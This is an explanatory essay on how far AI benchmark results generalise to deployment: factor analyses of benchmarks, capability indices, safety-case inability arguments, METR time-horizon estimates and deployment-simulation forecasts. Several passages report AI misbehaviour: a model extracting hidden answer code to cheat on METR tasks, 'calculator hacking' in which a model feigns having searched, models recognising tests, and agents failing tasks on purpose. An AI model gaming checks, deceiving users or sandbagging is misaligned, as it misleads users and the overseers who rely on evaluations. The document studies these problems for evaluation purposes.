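The average success rate can be good even when the success rate on one kind of task is very bad. Reynolds describes a hypothetical law firm that tests a research assistant on two kinds of request in employment law. After lawyers have reviewed the memos, 1 in 200 on termination clauses still has a substantive defect, compared with 18 in 200 on notice periods. The firm tolerates a defect rate of up to 3%. If four-fifths of its requests concern termination clauses and the rest concern notice periods, the average defect rate is 2.2%, which looks acceptable even though 9% of the memos on notice periods are defective.

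A stable average can also hide changes in scores on individual questions. Reynolds cites experiments in which Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. In a typical comparison, the average score moved by less than one percentage point, but scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven, because gains on some questions cancelled out losses on others.

As the payment-system example showed, a rare kind of task can account for most of the possible harm, and a random sample may miss it. If one task in 2,000 could destroy the firm's customer records, a random sample of 1,000 tasks has a 61% chance of including no such task, so most evaluations of that size would provide no evidence about that risk.

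Some kinds of task also require a higher success rate than others. Raji and colleagues quote an example from the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff. Botanists might be satisfied with 80% accuracy in classifying irises, but someone who wants to eat a wild mushroom needs at least 99% accuracy about whether it is poisonous. An every-kind claim therefore needs a threshold for each kind, which someone has to set by considering the consequences of failure.

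### Goodman's riddle

Another difficulty would remain even if the benchmark were large and the mix of work never changed. In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman asked why we expect the next emerald to be green. He invented the word "grue" for things that are either green and first examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both descriptions, but "all emeralds are grue" predicts that emeralds first examined after the date will be blue.

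Reynolds applies this riddle to benchmarks. If a system correctly answers legal questions that come with all the necessary texts, its successes fit both "legal reasoning" and "answering legal questions with the texts supplied". Both descriptions cover every benchmark question, but only the first covers a request for which the system has to find the current law itself. Similarly, success in law, mathematics and programming is consistent with either a general ability or a set of narrower abilities that all depend on familiar formats, short tasks or material seen in training.

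Probability theory shows why more questions of the same type don't help. If $E$ is the benchmark result, and $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the broad and narrow descriptions, then

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}.$$

When both descriptions predict the result equally well, the ratio $P(E \mid H_1)/P(E \mid H_2)$ is 1 and the odds do not change, even after 10,000 questions. Suppose the evaluator then tries ten requests without supplied texts, for which the broad description predicts 90% success and the narrow one 30%. If the system succeeds on eight of them, the odds shift by a factor of about 134 in favour of the broad description.

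Goodman's riddle applies to all inductive reasoning, yet people reasonably expect future emeralds to be green. Goodman's answer was that "green" is entrenched, meaning that people have used it successfully in many past predictions. "Legal reasoning" has a similar record for human lawyers, since someone who can analyse a statute can usually also look one up. Its record for AI systems is much shorter, and it is poor for the legal research tools that hallucinated despite drawing on authoritative databases. The broad description may still be true, but the evaluator needs a reason to prefer it, or a test on which the two descriptions disagree.

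### Why benchmark scores rise together

The broad description has some support, because AI systems that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, including benchmarks with very different content. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that the systems rank in the same order on both. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

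The psychologist Charles Spearman found a similar pattern in people's test results in 1904 and explained it by a general factor, which he called $g$. In the simplest version,

$$z_{mb} = \lambda_b\,g_m + e_{mb},$$

where $z_{mb}$ is the standardised score of system $m$ on benchmark $b$, $g_m$ is the system's general ability, $\lambda_b$ is how strongly the benchmark depends on it, and $e_{mb}$ is everything else. If two benchmarks both have $\lambda = 0.89$ and nothing else in common, their correlation is $0.89^2$, or about 0.79. Factor analysis works backwards from the correlations to estimate how many such factors there are and how much each one explains.

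*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed scores on twelve benchmarks, four of which, including GDPval, represent paid professional work or tasks with tools. The main analysis used the 96 model configurations (models at particular effort settings) that had scores on all twelve. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. When Zhu extracted three factors, the largest accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks shared. Only one factor met the rule Zhu had set in advance for keeping factors, and the four work benchmarks didn't form a separate one.

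*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a single factor, which explained 75% of the total variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Both studies took their scores from the same company, Artificial Analysis, so they do not independently confirm each other. However, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) used a different leaderboard and 19 types of problem from BIG-Bench Hard, and its largest factor explained 72% of the shared variance.

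The best argument for generalising to untested tasks is that many kinds of work require an agent to understand instructions, plan and notice its own mistakes. If training improves those abilities, the agent should also get better at tasks that no benchmark includes. A defender of this view needs good grounds for thinking that most tasks depend on the same abilities, but doesn't need a list of all tasks.

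The number of factors is less settled than these percentages suggest. The same kind of rule gave one factor in Zhu's data and five in Kearns's. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a borderline second dimension, which separates models good at agentic tasks but weak at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite profile. The structure may also change as developers adopt new methods. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) studied models released between 2019 and 2025. According to Reynolds, one component explained 92% of the variance on four benchmarks in 2023–2024, but only 64% after the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. Krakauer calls the analysis preliminary, and four benchmarks are too few to confirm a second factor.

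### What the Epoch Capabilities Index assumes

Epoch AI has turned the idea of a general factor into a widely used measure. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combined 41 benchmarks at the time of Epoch AI's *Overview*. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model $m$ has one capability number $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The model's expected score is

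$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}.$$

A model scores 50% on average when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise beyond that point. For example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. When a model's capability rises from 145 to 150, its expected score rises from 49% to 59% on WeirdML and from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

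Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from the published scores. It sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a value of 130 and GPT-5 a value of 150, and it includes a model only if at least four of its scores are neither very high nor very low. The formula assumes a single number is enough to describe a model. That can't be exactly right, and Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may have a low index even if it is very capable in its field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* calculates separate values from benchmarks in one field, such as mathematics, to show how much the choice of benchmarks matters.

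Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and describes its absolute values as "meaningless by themselves". The index is meant to compare models, including models released so far apart that no single benchmark suits both.

### From the order of systems to the success rate of one

A correlation measures whether the systems that do better on one set of tasks also do better on another, but the firm wants to know how often one system will succeed. Suppose three agents score 60%, 70% and 80% on the existing benchmarks. On a new kind of work, they might score 90%, 92% and 94%, or 1%, 2% and 3%. The correlation with the existing benchmarks is 1 in both cases.

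The formula for the Capabilities Index has the same gap. If a model has a capability of 150 and a new kind of work has a slope of 0.1, the expected success rate is 88% if the work's difficulty is 130 and 12% if it is 170. Nobody can estimate the difficulty without running some systems on the new work, so the index can't predict success on untested kinds of work. After a few systems have been tested on it, the index can help to predict how the others will do.

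Chess shows the risk of skipping this step. In an essay on METR's early time-horizon results, Epoch AI reports a rough calculation that computers of the early 1990s would have had time horizons of hours or days if measured on chess. Those computers could do almost no other work that takes a person an hour. Modern systems are far more general, but their time horizons for software and for work on a screen have still differed enormously.

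Some of the correlation also comes from comparing old systems with new ones. Across children aged 5 to 15, height is strongly correlated with vocabulary, but among ten-year-olds the correlation is weak. Epoch AI cautions that models released years apart will differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations between benchmarks. When Kearns adjusted for model size, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the largest factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but this drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 33. For a buyer choosing between agents released at about the same time, general ability is still probably less informative than the unadjusted figures suggest.

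Even the ranking of systems on benchmarks may not hold for new tasks. Benchmark designers favour tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so benchmark scores may correlate partly because the benchmarks share these features. Reynolds describes a study by Jung and colleagues of language models' answers to psychological questionnaires. Scores on the questionnaires correlated with one another much as psychologists would expect, but for sexism and racism, the models' ranking on the questionnaires was the reverse of their ranking by behaviour in related tasks. The study concerned attitudes, so it is only indirect evidence about ability on deployment tasks.

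### Predictions on held-out benchmarks

The general-ability argument would be much stronger if evaluators could predict success rates on work they had held out. Zhu took a step in this direction by predicting systems' scores on each of the four work benchmarks from their scores on the other eleven benchmarks.

| What the prediction used | Share of variance explained | Typical error, in standard deviations |
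|---|---|---|
| Release timing and scale | 46% | 0.74 |
| Average score on the other benchmarks | 77% | 0.47 |
| Three factors from the other benchmarks | 81% | 0.43 |

If systems' scores on the target benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their average score on the other benchmarks predicts them with a typical error of about nine points. The small further gain in accuracy from using three factors disappeared when Zhu used tree-based prediction methods, though those methods were less accurate overall.

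However, Zhu fitted each prediction formula to the target scores of about four-fifths of the systems and tested it on the rest, so the formula already reflected how hard the target benchmark was. The other eleven benchmarks also included the remaining three work benchmarks. Zhu notes that withholding all four work benchmarks at once would be a stricter test, but did not run it.

In a harder test, Kearns took each of the 19 types of problem in turn and estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. He then fitted a formula to the lowest 80% of scores on the type he had set aside, and used it to predict the highest 20%. His method predicted scores on word problems about tables of penguins very well, with a mean squared error of 0.08 on a log-odds scale, but the error for puzzles about sequences of events was 5.9. If we ignore any allowance for guessing, the typical error would turn a true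 score of 50% into a prediction of about 43% or 57% for the penguin problems, and about 8% or 92% for the sequences. Even in this test, Kearns used most of the scores on each type of problem to predict the rest.

A proper test of the average claim would start from a list of domains, such as bookkeeping or contract review. Evaluators would draw 20 domains at random and set aside every result from them, including results from older systems. They would then publish a predicted success rate for each domain before any system attempted the work. If 19 of the 20 predictions were within ten percentage points of the actual rate, the evaluators could be 95% confident that their method is that accurate for at least 78% of the domains on the list. Neither Zhu nor Kearns ran such a test. METR ran checks on left-out families, but all the families came from one suite.

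Success would be strong evidence for claims about the average across the listed domains, but weaker evidence for claims about every kind of task, because the method could still be badly wrong about up to a fifth of the domains. This evidence also wouldn't cover work that the list omits.

### Closed deployments

A claim about all deployment tasks can be sound if the firm decides what the tasks are. Suppose it allows its agent to upgrade only 30 named libraries in each of two programs, starting from a fixed copy of the code. There are then 60 tasks, and the firm can test them all. If it runs each task 50 times and sees no failures in these 3,000 runs, it can be 95% confident that the average failure rate is below about 0.1%, with each task counted equally. For any single task, the limit is about 6%, because only 50 of the runs test it. If the agent also always gets the same result when it repeats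 a task, one successful run of each task is enough to support the claim about all of them. But once engineers change the code, the tasks change too, because they start from a different state.

Most firms can't list all their tasks, but some can write a rule that limits them. The law firm in Reynolds's example considers only requests in English about Ontario law that state the relevant dates and facts and ask one of two questions. It tests each kind of request on 200 later files, with a fixed version of the software, a fixed database and a written procedure for lawyers' review. On termination clauses, one defective memo in 200 gives an upper limit of 2.35% on the defect rate, which is within the firm's tolerance of 3%. The firm can then make a claim about average performance on all the termination-clause requests that its rule admits, as long as the software, the database and the review procedure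 stay the same. It can't make that claim about requests on notice, because its tests found too many defects.

Reynolds adds that the firm must choose any narrower use before it sees the results, as with any inclusion rule. Someone also has to enforce the rule. If staff wrongly admit 3 requests in every 100, and the assistant might fail on all of them, the upper limit on the defect rate rises from 2.35% to about 5.3%. The firm's claim would then no longer hold for all the requests its assistant receives, even though its test of the permitted requests was sound.

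## What can be claimed without a representative benchmark

Few firms can restrict an agent to tasks they have already tested. Most firms can still use a benchmark that doesn't represent their work to try to show that an agent's success rate is above or below some limit, that one agent is better than another, or that agents are improving at a certain rate. Each of these claims requires its own assumptions. A firm can also test the agent on a random sample of its own tickets instead of relying on a benchmark.

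### Upper and lower limits

Suppose the firm draws 50 of its unclear requests at random, and an engineer rewrites each one to state exactly what the colleague wanted. The agent solves 10 of them. The original requests also require the agent to work out what is wanted, so it should do no better on them. At 95% confidence, its success rate on the firm's unclear requests is therefore below about 32%. The firm can set this upper limit even though the rewritten requests don't represent the originals, because it knows in which direction they differ.

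This narrows the worst-case bounds on the deployment success rate, counted by tickets, from 58–78% to 58–64%, before allowing for sampling error on the tested kinds of ticket. Unclear requests are a fifth of all tickets, so they can now add at most 6 percentage points instead of 20.

Lower limits work the other way round. If the agent repairs 45 of 50 randomly chosen bugs without being able to run the program's tests, it should do at least as well when it can run them. Its success rate on the firm's bug fixes is then probably above 80%. In symbols,

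$$p_{\text{easier}} \ge p_{\text{target}} \ge p_{\text{harder}},$$

so a low success rate on easier tasks limits the target rate from above, and a high one on harder tasks limits it from below. The other two results are much less useful. If the agent had solved 48 of the 50 rewritten requests, the firm would have learned little about the originals.

| Premise | For an upper limit | For a lower limit |
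|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | The test tasks are no harder than the target tasks | The test tasks are no easier |
| Effort | The agent does its best | The agent tries no harder than it will in use |
| Tools and prompts | At least as good as those in use | No better than those in use |
| Scoring | Good work does not fail | Bad work and cheating do not pass |

People tend to judge a task's difficulty by how hard it is for them, which can be misleading. OpenAI's o1, for example, did better on METR's document search after the instructions became vaguer. A test can also be easier than real work in one respect and harder in another. In METR's study of maintainers, the agents had clear bug reports, which made the task easier, but only one attempt, which made it harder. Unless someone shows which difference matters more, the agents' results set neither an upper nor a lower limit on success in ordinary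 use.

An upper limit on an agent's performance can be too low if the agent refuses a task or fails it on purpose. Poor tools can also make the limit too low, but how much this matters depends on the claim. The firm only needs to know how the agent performs with the firm's own tools, whereas a claim that a model can't do something dangerous has to hold for the best tools any user might build.

### Inability arguments in safety cases

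A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Industries such as nuclear energy and aviation use safety cases, and AI researchers have begun to adapt them. The simplest kind for AI, called an inability argument, is that the system could not cause the harm in question even without safeguards.

*Safety Cases* (2024) describes the usual steps in arguing that an AI system is unable to cause unacceptable harm. A red team lists ways in which users or the system itself could cause such harm, then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out those plans. The developers train the system specifically on these tasks, for example with human demonstrations, and it still fails. The argument also assumes that this training reliably brings out whatever ability the system has, that the system stays incapable if it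 learns or people modify it after release, and that the red team is about as good as the users at thinking of harmful plans.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, made such an argument for cyberattacks. They start with the least demanding dangerous scenarios, since a system that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. In one scenario, the AI system enables a technical non-expert to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next level of attacker. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which competitors break into practice systems. Developers must show that the AI system doesn't raise a non-expert to the apprentice's level on these exercises.

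Each step depends on what Goemans and colleagues call side-claims, one of which is that the exercises and test conditions represent real attacks. An inability argument could rest on a weaker premise. If a model fails exercises that are easier than real attacks, that is still good evidence of inability, even though the exercises are unrepresentative. The argument fails if the exercises are harder than real attacks, perhaps because the rules forbid a tool that any real attacker would have. It also can't cover new types of attack, because nobody can write proxy tasks for them in advance, so the template relies on monitoring after release to catch them.

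### Inability judgements in 2026

In June 2026, METR (2026) assessed whether OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research, but METR's time-horizon suite produced no usable upper limit. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. As a result, the estimated horizon depended mainly on how METR counted the cheating.

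| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

The first and last rows are roughly worst-case bounds. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting all cheating as failure tends to underestimate its ability, and counting it all as success tends to overestimate it. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. This judgement is reasonable, but it relies on comparison and extrapolation rather than on failure at easier tasks, and OpenAI supplied the other scores. OpenAI also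 had to approve the report, though METR says this changed none of its conclusions.

Anthropic had a similar difficulty in February with Claude Opus 4.6, which had reached the top of most of its autonomy tests. Its risk report therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was very low but finds the report's evidence inadequate. The lowest probability that respondents could choose was "<50%", so even a unanimous answer would have left considerable doubt. Five respondents at first gave higher answers, and Anthropic followed up only with them. METR was persuaded that the risk was very low partly by its own tests and partly by the lack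 of any credible report, after the model had been public for months, that it had automated a risky field of research.

The risk report also assumed that models would automate AI research before other dangerous kinds of research, so it treated AI research as an "early proxy". METR thinks this assumption is probably right but says it needs an explicit argument. METR also objects that a model could speed up AI progress dangerously while people still set the direction of research. In that case, the harm requires less than the tested ability, so a model that lacks that ability could still cause the harm.

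Developers can also infer that a model lacks a capability if a stronger model lacks it. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which reports the tests run before release, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the model didn't cross its threshold for automating AI research, because it was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This inference is sound if Mythos 5 is below the threshold and Sonnet 5 has no advantage in parts of research that the evaluations leave out. In July, Anthropic rated Claude Opus 5 as comparable to Mythos 5 at AI research, and also judged directly that Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its research staff.

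Some test results can't establish either an upper or a lower bound on a model's capability in deployment. In September, Anthropic classed Mythos 5.1's result on a simulated influence campaign as inconclusive, although the model scored in the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation. The test appeared saturated, so it could no longer establish an upper bound. A high score didn't establish a lower bound either, because the targets were simulated people, who may be easier to manipulate than real ones.

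Harder tests could restore upper limits for a while, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), an essay by a METR employee, estimates that just having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than $1 million. The author expects that by mid-2027, if progress continues at its current rate, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities.

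### Comparing two agents

If the firm only has to choose between two agents, it doesn't need either agent's exact success rate. Let $R_m$ be the deployment success rate of agent $m$, $B_m$ its benchmark score and $b_m$ the difference between them. Then

$$B_1 - B_2 = (R_1 - R_2) + (b_1 - b_2).$$

If the benchmark overstates both agents' performance on the firm's tickets by the same amount, the gap between their benchmark scores equals the gap on the tickets. Suppose the agents score 72% and 64% on the benchmark. If both score 20 points lower on the tickets, the first still leads by 52% to 44%. But if the first scores 24 points lower and the second only 10, the second leads by 54% to 48%.

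A benchmark can also rank agents correctly when its bias differs between them, as long as a higher deployment success rate always goes with a higher benchmark score. The difference in scores may then not match the difference in deployment success rates, which matters if the better agent costs more.

A benchmark is unlikely to bias two agents' scores in the same way when their developers train them differently. For example, tests that ignore code quality would hide the weakness that maintainers found in GPT-5's repairs. Running both agents on the same tasks does remove some of the luck from the comparison. METR notes that error bars for comparisons between models are somewhat narrower than those for individual horizons, because the models' results are correlated.

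### METR's defence of its growth rate

A growth rate compares results from different dates, so an error that multiplies every result by the same factor doesn't change it. If METR's tasks made every system's time horizon look ten times too long, the estimated doubling time would still be correct. The true horizons would reach any given length 3.3 doublings later than estimated, or about two years later at one doubling every seven months.

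In a January 2026 note on the limitations of METR's original paper, one of its main authors defends the paper on these grounds. The author concedes that individual horizons are imprecise and that nobody knows whether the true figure for Claude Opus 4.5 is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, but considers the most important result to be the slope of the long-run trend, with horizons doubling every six to seven months. The paper also extended the trend to predict a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. The author argues that the slope is robust because the tasks' lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, so even an error that grows with length would hardly change it.

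The arithmetic supports this for the whole period since 2019. A factor of 10,000 is about 13.3 doublings. If measured horizons grew by that much, but METR overestimated the length of its longest tasks by a factor of two relative to its shortest, the true growth would be about 12.3 doublings, and the doubling time would rise from 196 days to about 212.

Over short periods, the same error matters far more. According to the note, horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper appeared, doubling every 3.5 months. If the long tasks were half as long as METR estimated, and this affected only the newest systems, horizons would have grown threefold, doubling every 5.7 months, and much of the apparent acceleration would disappear. The note's author acknowledges this weakness and credits the point to a colleague, Tom Cunningham. Most of the longer tasks have only estimated times, so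 a consistent error in those estimates could distort the measured acceleration in 2025.

METR's switch to a larger suite offers a second test. METR (2026) reports the same long-run doubling time, 196 days, with the old and new suites. This is weaker support than it seems, because METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite and reused those models' old estimates. The estimated doubling time since 2023 is about a fifth shorter with the new suite.

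A bias that grows over time would be more serious than a constant one. Suppose measured horizons double every six months for two years, while training on automatically graded tasks raises their exaggeration from twofold to eightfold. Two of the four measured doublings then come from the growing exaggeration, and the true doubling time is 12 months. The limited evidence doesn't suggest a bias that large. Up to mid-2025, AI systems improved about as fast on METR's messier tasks and on screen work as on its cleaner software tasks, though neither comparison included very messy work or later systems.

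The defence is therefore convincing for the long-run growth rate on tasks like METR's, but much less so for the recent acceleration. It doesn't support the 2030 prediction, because that date depends on the level of the horizons as well as their growth rate.

### A random sample of the firm's own tickets

The firm cannot infer from any of these claims what share of its tickets an agent would handle. The most direct way to find out is to test the agent on a sample of those tickets.

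1. The firm writes down its inclusion rule, weights and success standard before anyone runs the agent.
2. A computer draws tickets at random from all those in the log that satisfy the rule.
3. The firm freezes the system, which includes the model version, prompt, tools and budget. If the vendor updates the model halfway through, the result describes a mixture of two systems.
4. Maintainers judge the changes by their usual standard, without knowing who wrote them. The firm can mix in its engineers' own repairs, which also shows how often the maintainers reject human work.
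5. The firm repeats the test on tickets from a later period. If staff improved the prompt after seeing the first results, only the second sample gives a fair estimate.

For a margin of error of five percentage points at 95% confidence, the firm needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{0.05^2}$$

tickets, where $p$ is the success rate it expects. The largest value is 385, at $p = 0.5$. If the firm is confident that the rate will be near 72%, 310 are enough. These numbers give one overall figure, and the firm would need a sample of that size for each kind of task whose rate it wants to know as precisely. They also assume that tickets are independent. If the sampled tickets come in groups of three from the same fault, with a correlation of 0.4 within groups, the firm needs 693.

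If a maintainer needs half an hour to judge each ticket, judging 385 tickets takes about 190 hours. Another drawback of using past tickets is that the agent can't ask the colleague who filed one what she meant. When a request is unclear, someone who knows the case has to answer for her, without revealing more than she would have.

### Reynolds's design for legal research

Reynolds works through such a study for his hypothetical law firm. The firm develops its prompt, inclusion rule and marking scheme on older closed files, then tests the research assistant on 200 later requests about termination clauses and 200 about notice periods. Each request comes from a different client file, because requests from one file are likely to share facts and difficulties. No file supplies requests for both the development and test sets.

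Two lawyers independently list the authorities that each memo must cite before the assistant writes anything, because afterwards they might accept whatever it had found. The assistant then drafts two memos per request, one normally and one after the evaluators insert similar but irrelevant cases near the top of its search results. Different lawyers review the two drafts, and scorers who don't know which condition each memo came from mark it before and after review.

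The firm also sets its decision rule in advance. To approve a use, it must be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of reviewed memos have a substantive defect, and no memo may contain a citation that can't be traced to a source. Reynolds invented the following results to show how the rule works.

| Requests | Defective drafts | Defective after review | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clauses | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | Supported |
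| Termination clauses, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | Unresolved |
| Notice periods | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | Defeated |
| Notice periods, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | Defeated |

The second row is unresolved because two defects in 200 give an upper limit of 3.11%, just above the tolerance. With 200 requests, the assistant passes only if at most one memo is defective. If its true defect rate were 1%, well within the tolerance, the assistant would have only a 40% chance of passing. Reynolds calls the samples of 200 illustrative, and a firm that expected a rate near 1% would want considerably larger ones.

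If the result is good, the law firm can approve the assistant for termination clauses without deciding whether the model is good at legal reasoning in general. The result would not show that the developer's legal benchmark predicts performance at the firm, because the study covers one assistant with one benchmark score and can't show whether assistants with higher scores have fewer defects. Reynolds says the local evidence replaces the inference from the benchmark instead of confirming it. When the system or the review procedure changes, the firm can often reuse its inclusion rule and marking scheme for the new test.

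### Correcting automatic scores with a few human ones

A language model can judge thousands of tickets cheaply, but its judgements may be biased. In 2023, Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference, which uses a small sample of human scores to correct a large number of automatic ones. The estimated success rate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(X_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl[Y_j - f(X_j)\bigr],$$

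where $f(X)$ is the automatic score for a ticket, $Y$ is the human score, $N$ is the number of tickets with only an automatic score and $n$ is the number with both.

Suppose an automatic judge passes the agent's work on 70% of 5,000 tickets. On another 200 tickets, drawn at random, the judge passes 142 (71%) and the maintainers pass 116 (58%). The judge's pass rate is 13 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate for the 5,000 tickets is 57%.

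| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic judge alone, 5,000 tickets | 70% | 1.3 points |
| Maintainers alone, 200 tickets | 58% | 6.8 points |
| Both combined | 57% | 5.4 points |

The combined margin assumes that the judge and the maintainers disagree on 32 of the 200 tickets. To get the same margin from maintainers alone, the firm would have to pay them to score about 320 tickets. The saving is larger if the judge makes fewer mistakes. If the judge always scores too high by the same amount, the combined estimate is unaffected because the correction removes the bias. If the judge's errors vary enough from ticket to ticket, the combined estimate is less precise than the maintainers' scores alone.

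Guerdan and colleagues point out that the method assumes both groups of tickets come from the same distribution, and that whether a ticket gets a human score does not depend on its features. Suppose the judge's scores are 5 points too high on short changes and 21 points too high on long ones, and half of the changes are long. If busy maintainers score only the short ones, the firm will subtract 5 points instead of 13 and report 65%. Guerdan and colleagues' doubly robust method can correct for this if the firm recorded the length of each change and has human scores for at least some of the long ones.

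The firm should also remeasure the correction for each new agent, because a judge adjusted on earlier models can be far too lenient with newer ones, as happened with the Center for AI Safety's judge.

### From past tickets to live work

Success on past tickets may not carry over to live work, where staff choose what to delegate and have to deal with the results. *MetaRoute-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of programs that decide how to handle each request, recommends introducing such a program in four stages:

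- Replay: run it on past requests, with users' consent, and compare its choices with the current ones.
- Shadow mode: let it make choices about live requests without carrying them out.
- Limited use: let it handle only low-risk tasks, with strict limits on cost and time and a person to take over.
- Comparison: where the organisation allows it, decide at random who gets the program, or in what order different groups get it.

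Only the last stage shows what difference the program makes. If the firm lets engineers decide whether to use its agent, those who use it may already be faster, or may use it only for easy tickets.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines based on five principles. The outcome has to measure what the researchers care about, the AI system has to be the cause of any difference, the report has to state where the result applies, the statistics have to support the conclusion, and others have to be able to check the work. AI creates particular problems for establishing the cause. Engineers in the group without the agent may secretly use another one, colleagues may share the agent's output with them, and the vendor may update the model during the trial. If colleagues share a lot, the firm can randomise whole teams instead of individual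 engineers.

The guidelines recommend that researchers claim a new effect only at a significance level of 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05. A trial needs about 70% more tasks or participants to meet this threshold while keeping an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The guidelines also recommend treating one trial as evidence about one configuration of people, tasks and AI system, not about the effect of AI in general. A trial of the firm's agent on maintenance tickets would therefore be weak evidence about the agent's effect in the accounts department.

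### OpenAI's forecasts from ChatGPT traffic

The largest published evaluation of this kind measured misbehaviour rather than task success. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave in ChatGPT. They took a random sample of conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. GPT-5 then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as disallowed sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. After the release, the researchers repeated the checks on real conversations with the new model. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

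They compared the forecasts with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For the kinds of misbehaviour that both methods measured, when the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the new method predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases and the usual tests in 54%. Predicted and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so a forecast that nothing would change might also have a high correlation.

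The researchers also tested that simple forecast. For GPT-5.4, their method beat it on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but not on average, so the data did not support their hypothesis that the method would be more accurate. The method did better on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed substantially, but on only 3 of the 9 whose rates stayed about the same. This was the most rigorous test because the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the real rates, although they had updated their method after the model's release.

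The largest prediction error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the real product. Changes in what users asked for mattered less, and without the software differences the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Even a representative sample of tasks can therefore give a wrong prediction if the test conditions differ from those in deployment.

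The method largely solves the problem of models recognising tests. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of those from ordinary evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

### Private, dangerous and missing tasks

Privacy rules shrink the sampling frame. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and automatically removed identifying details. They also excluded business accounts, software that connects to the models directly, and conversations with attached files. The sample therefore contains none of the work that a firm does through a ChatGPT business account. If the firm samples its own log instead, removing customers' details from a billing ticket may also remove information the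 agent needs to solve it.

Outside researchers rarely have access to such logs. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, and the method correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Old public data are therefore somewhat useful for forecasting behaviour in conversations, but the study provides no evidence about agents that use tools.

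Some tasks are too dangerous to run live, since an untested agent could delete files or leak data. For tests based on its employees' coding work, OpenAI had a language model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. The imitator could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. Another model tried to tell the real sessions from the simulated ones and was wrong 49.5% of the time, which is no better than guessing. When the imitator lacked those aids, the judge was wrong only 11.6% of the time. Because both models were versions of GPT-5.4, they may have overlooked the same flaws. The firm could similarly test its agent on a copy of the payment system, which would show whether a repair works but not how customers react to a wrong charge.

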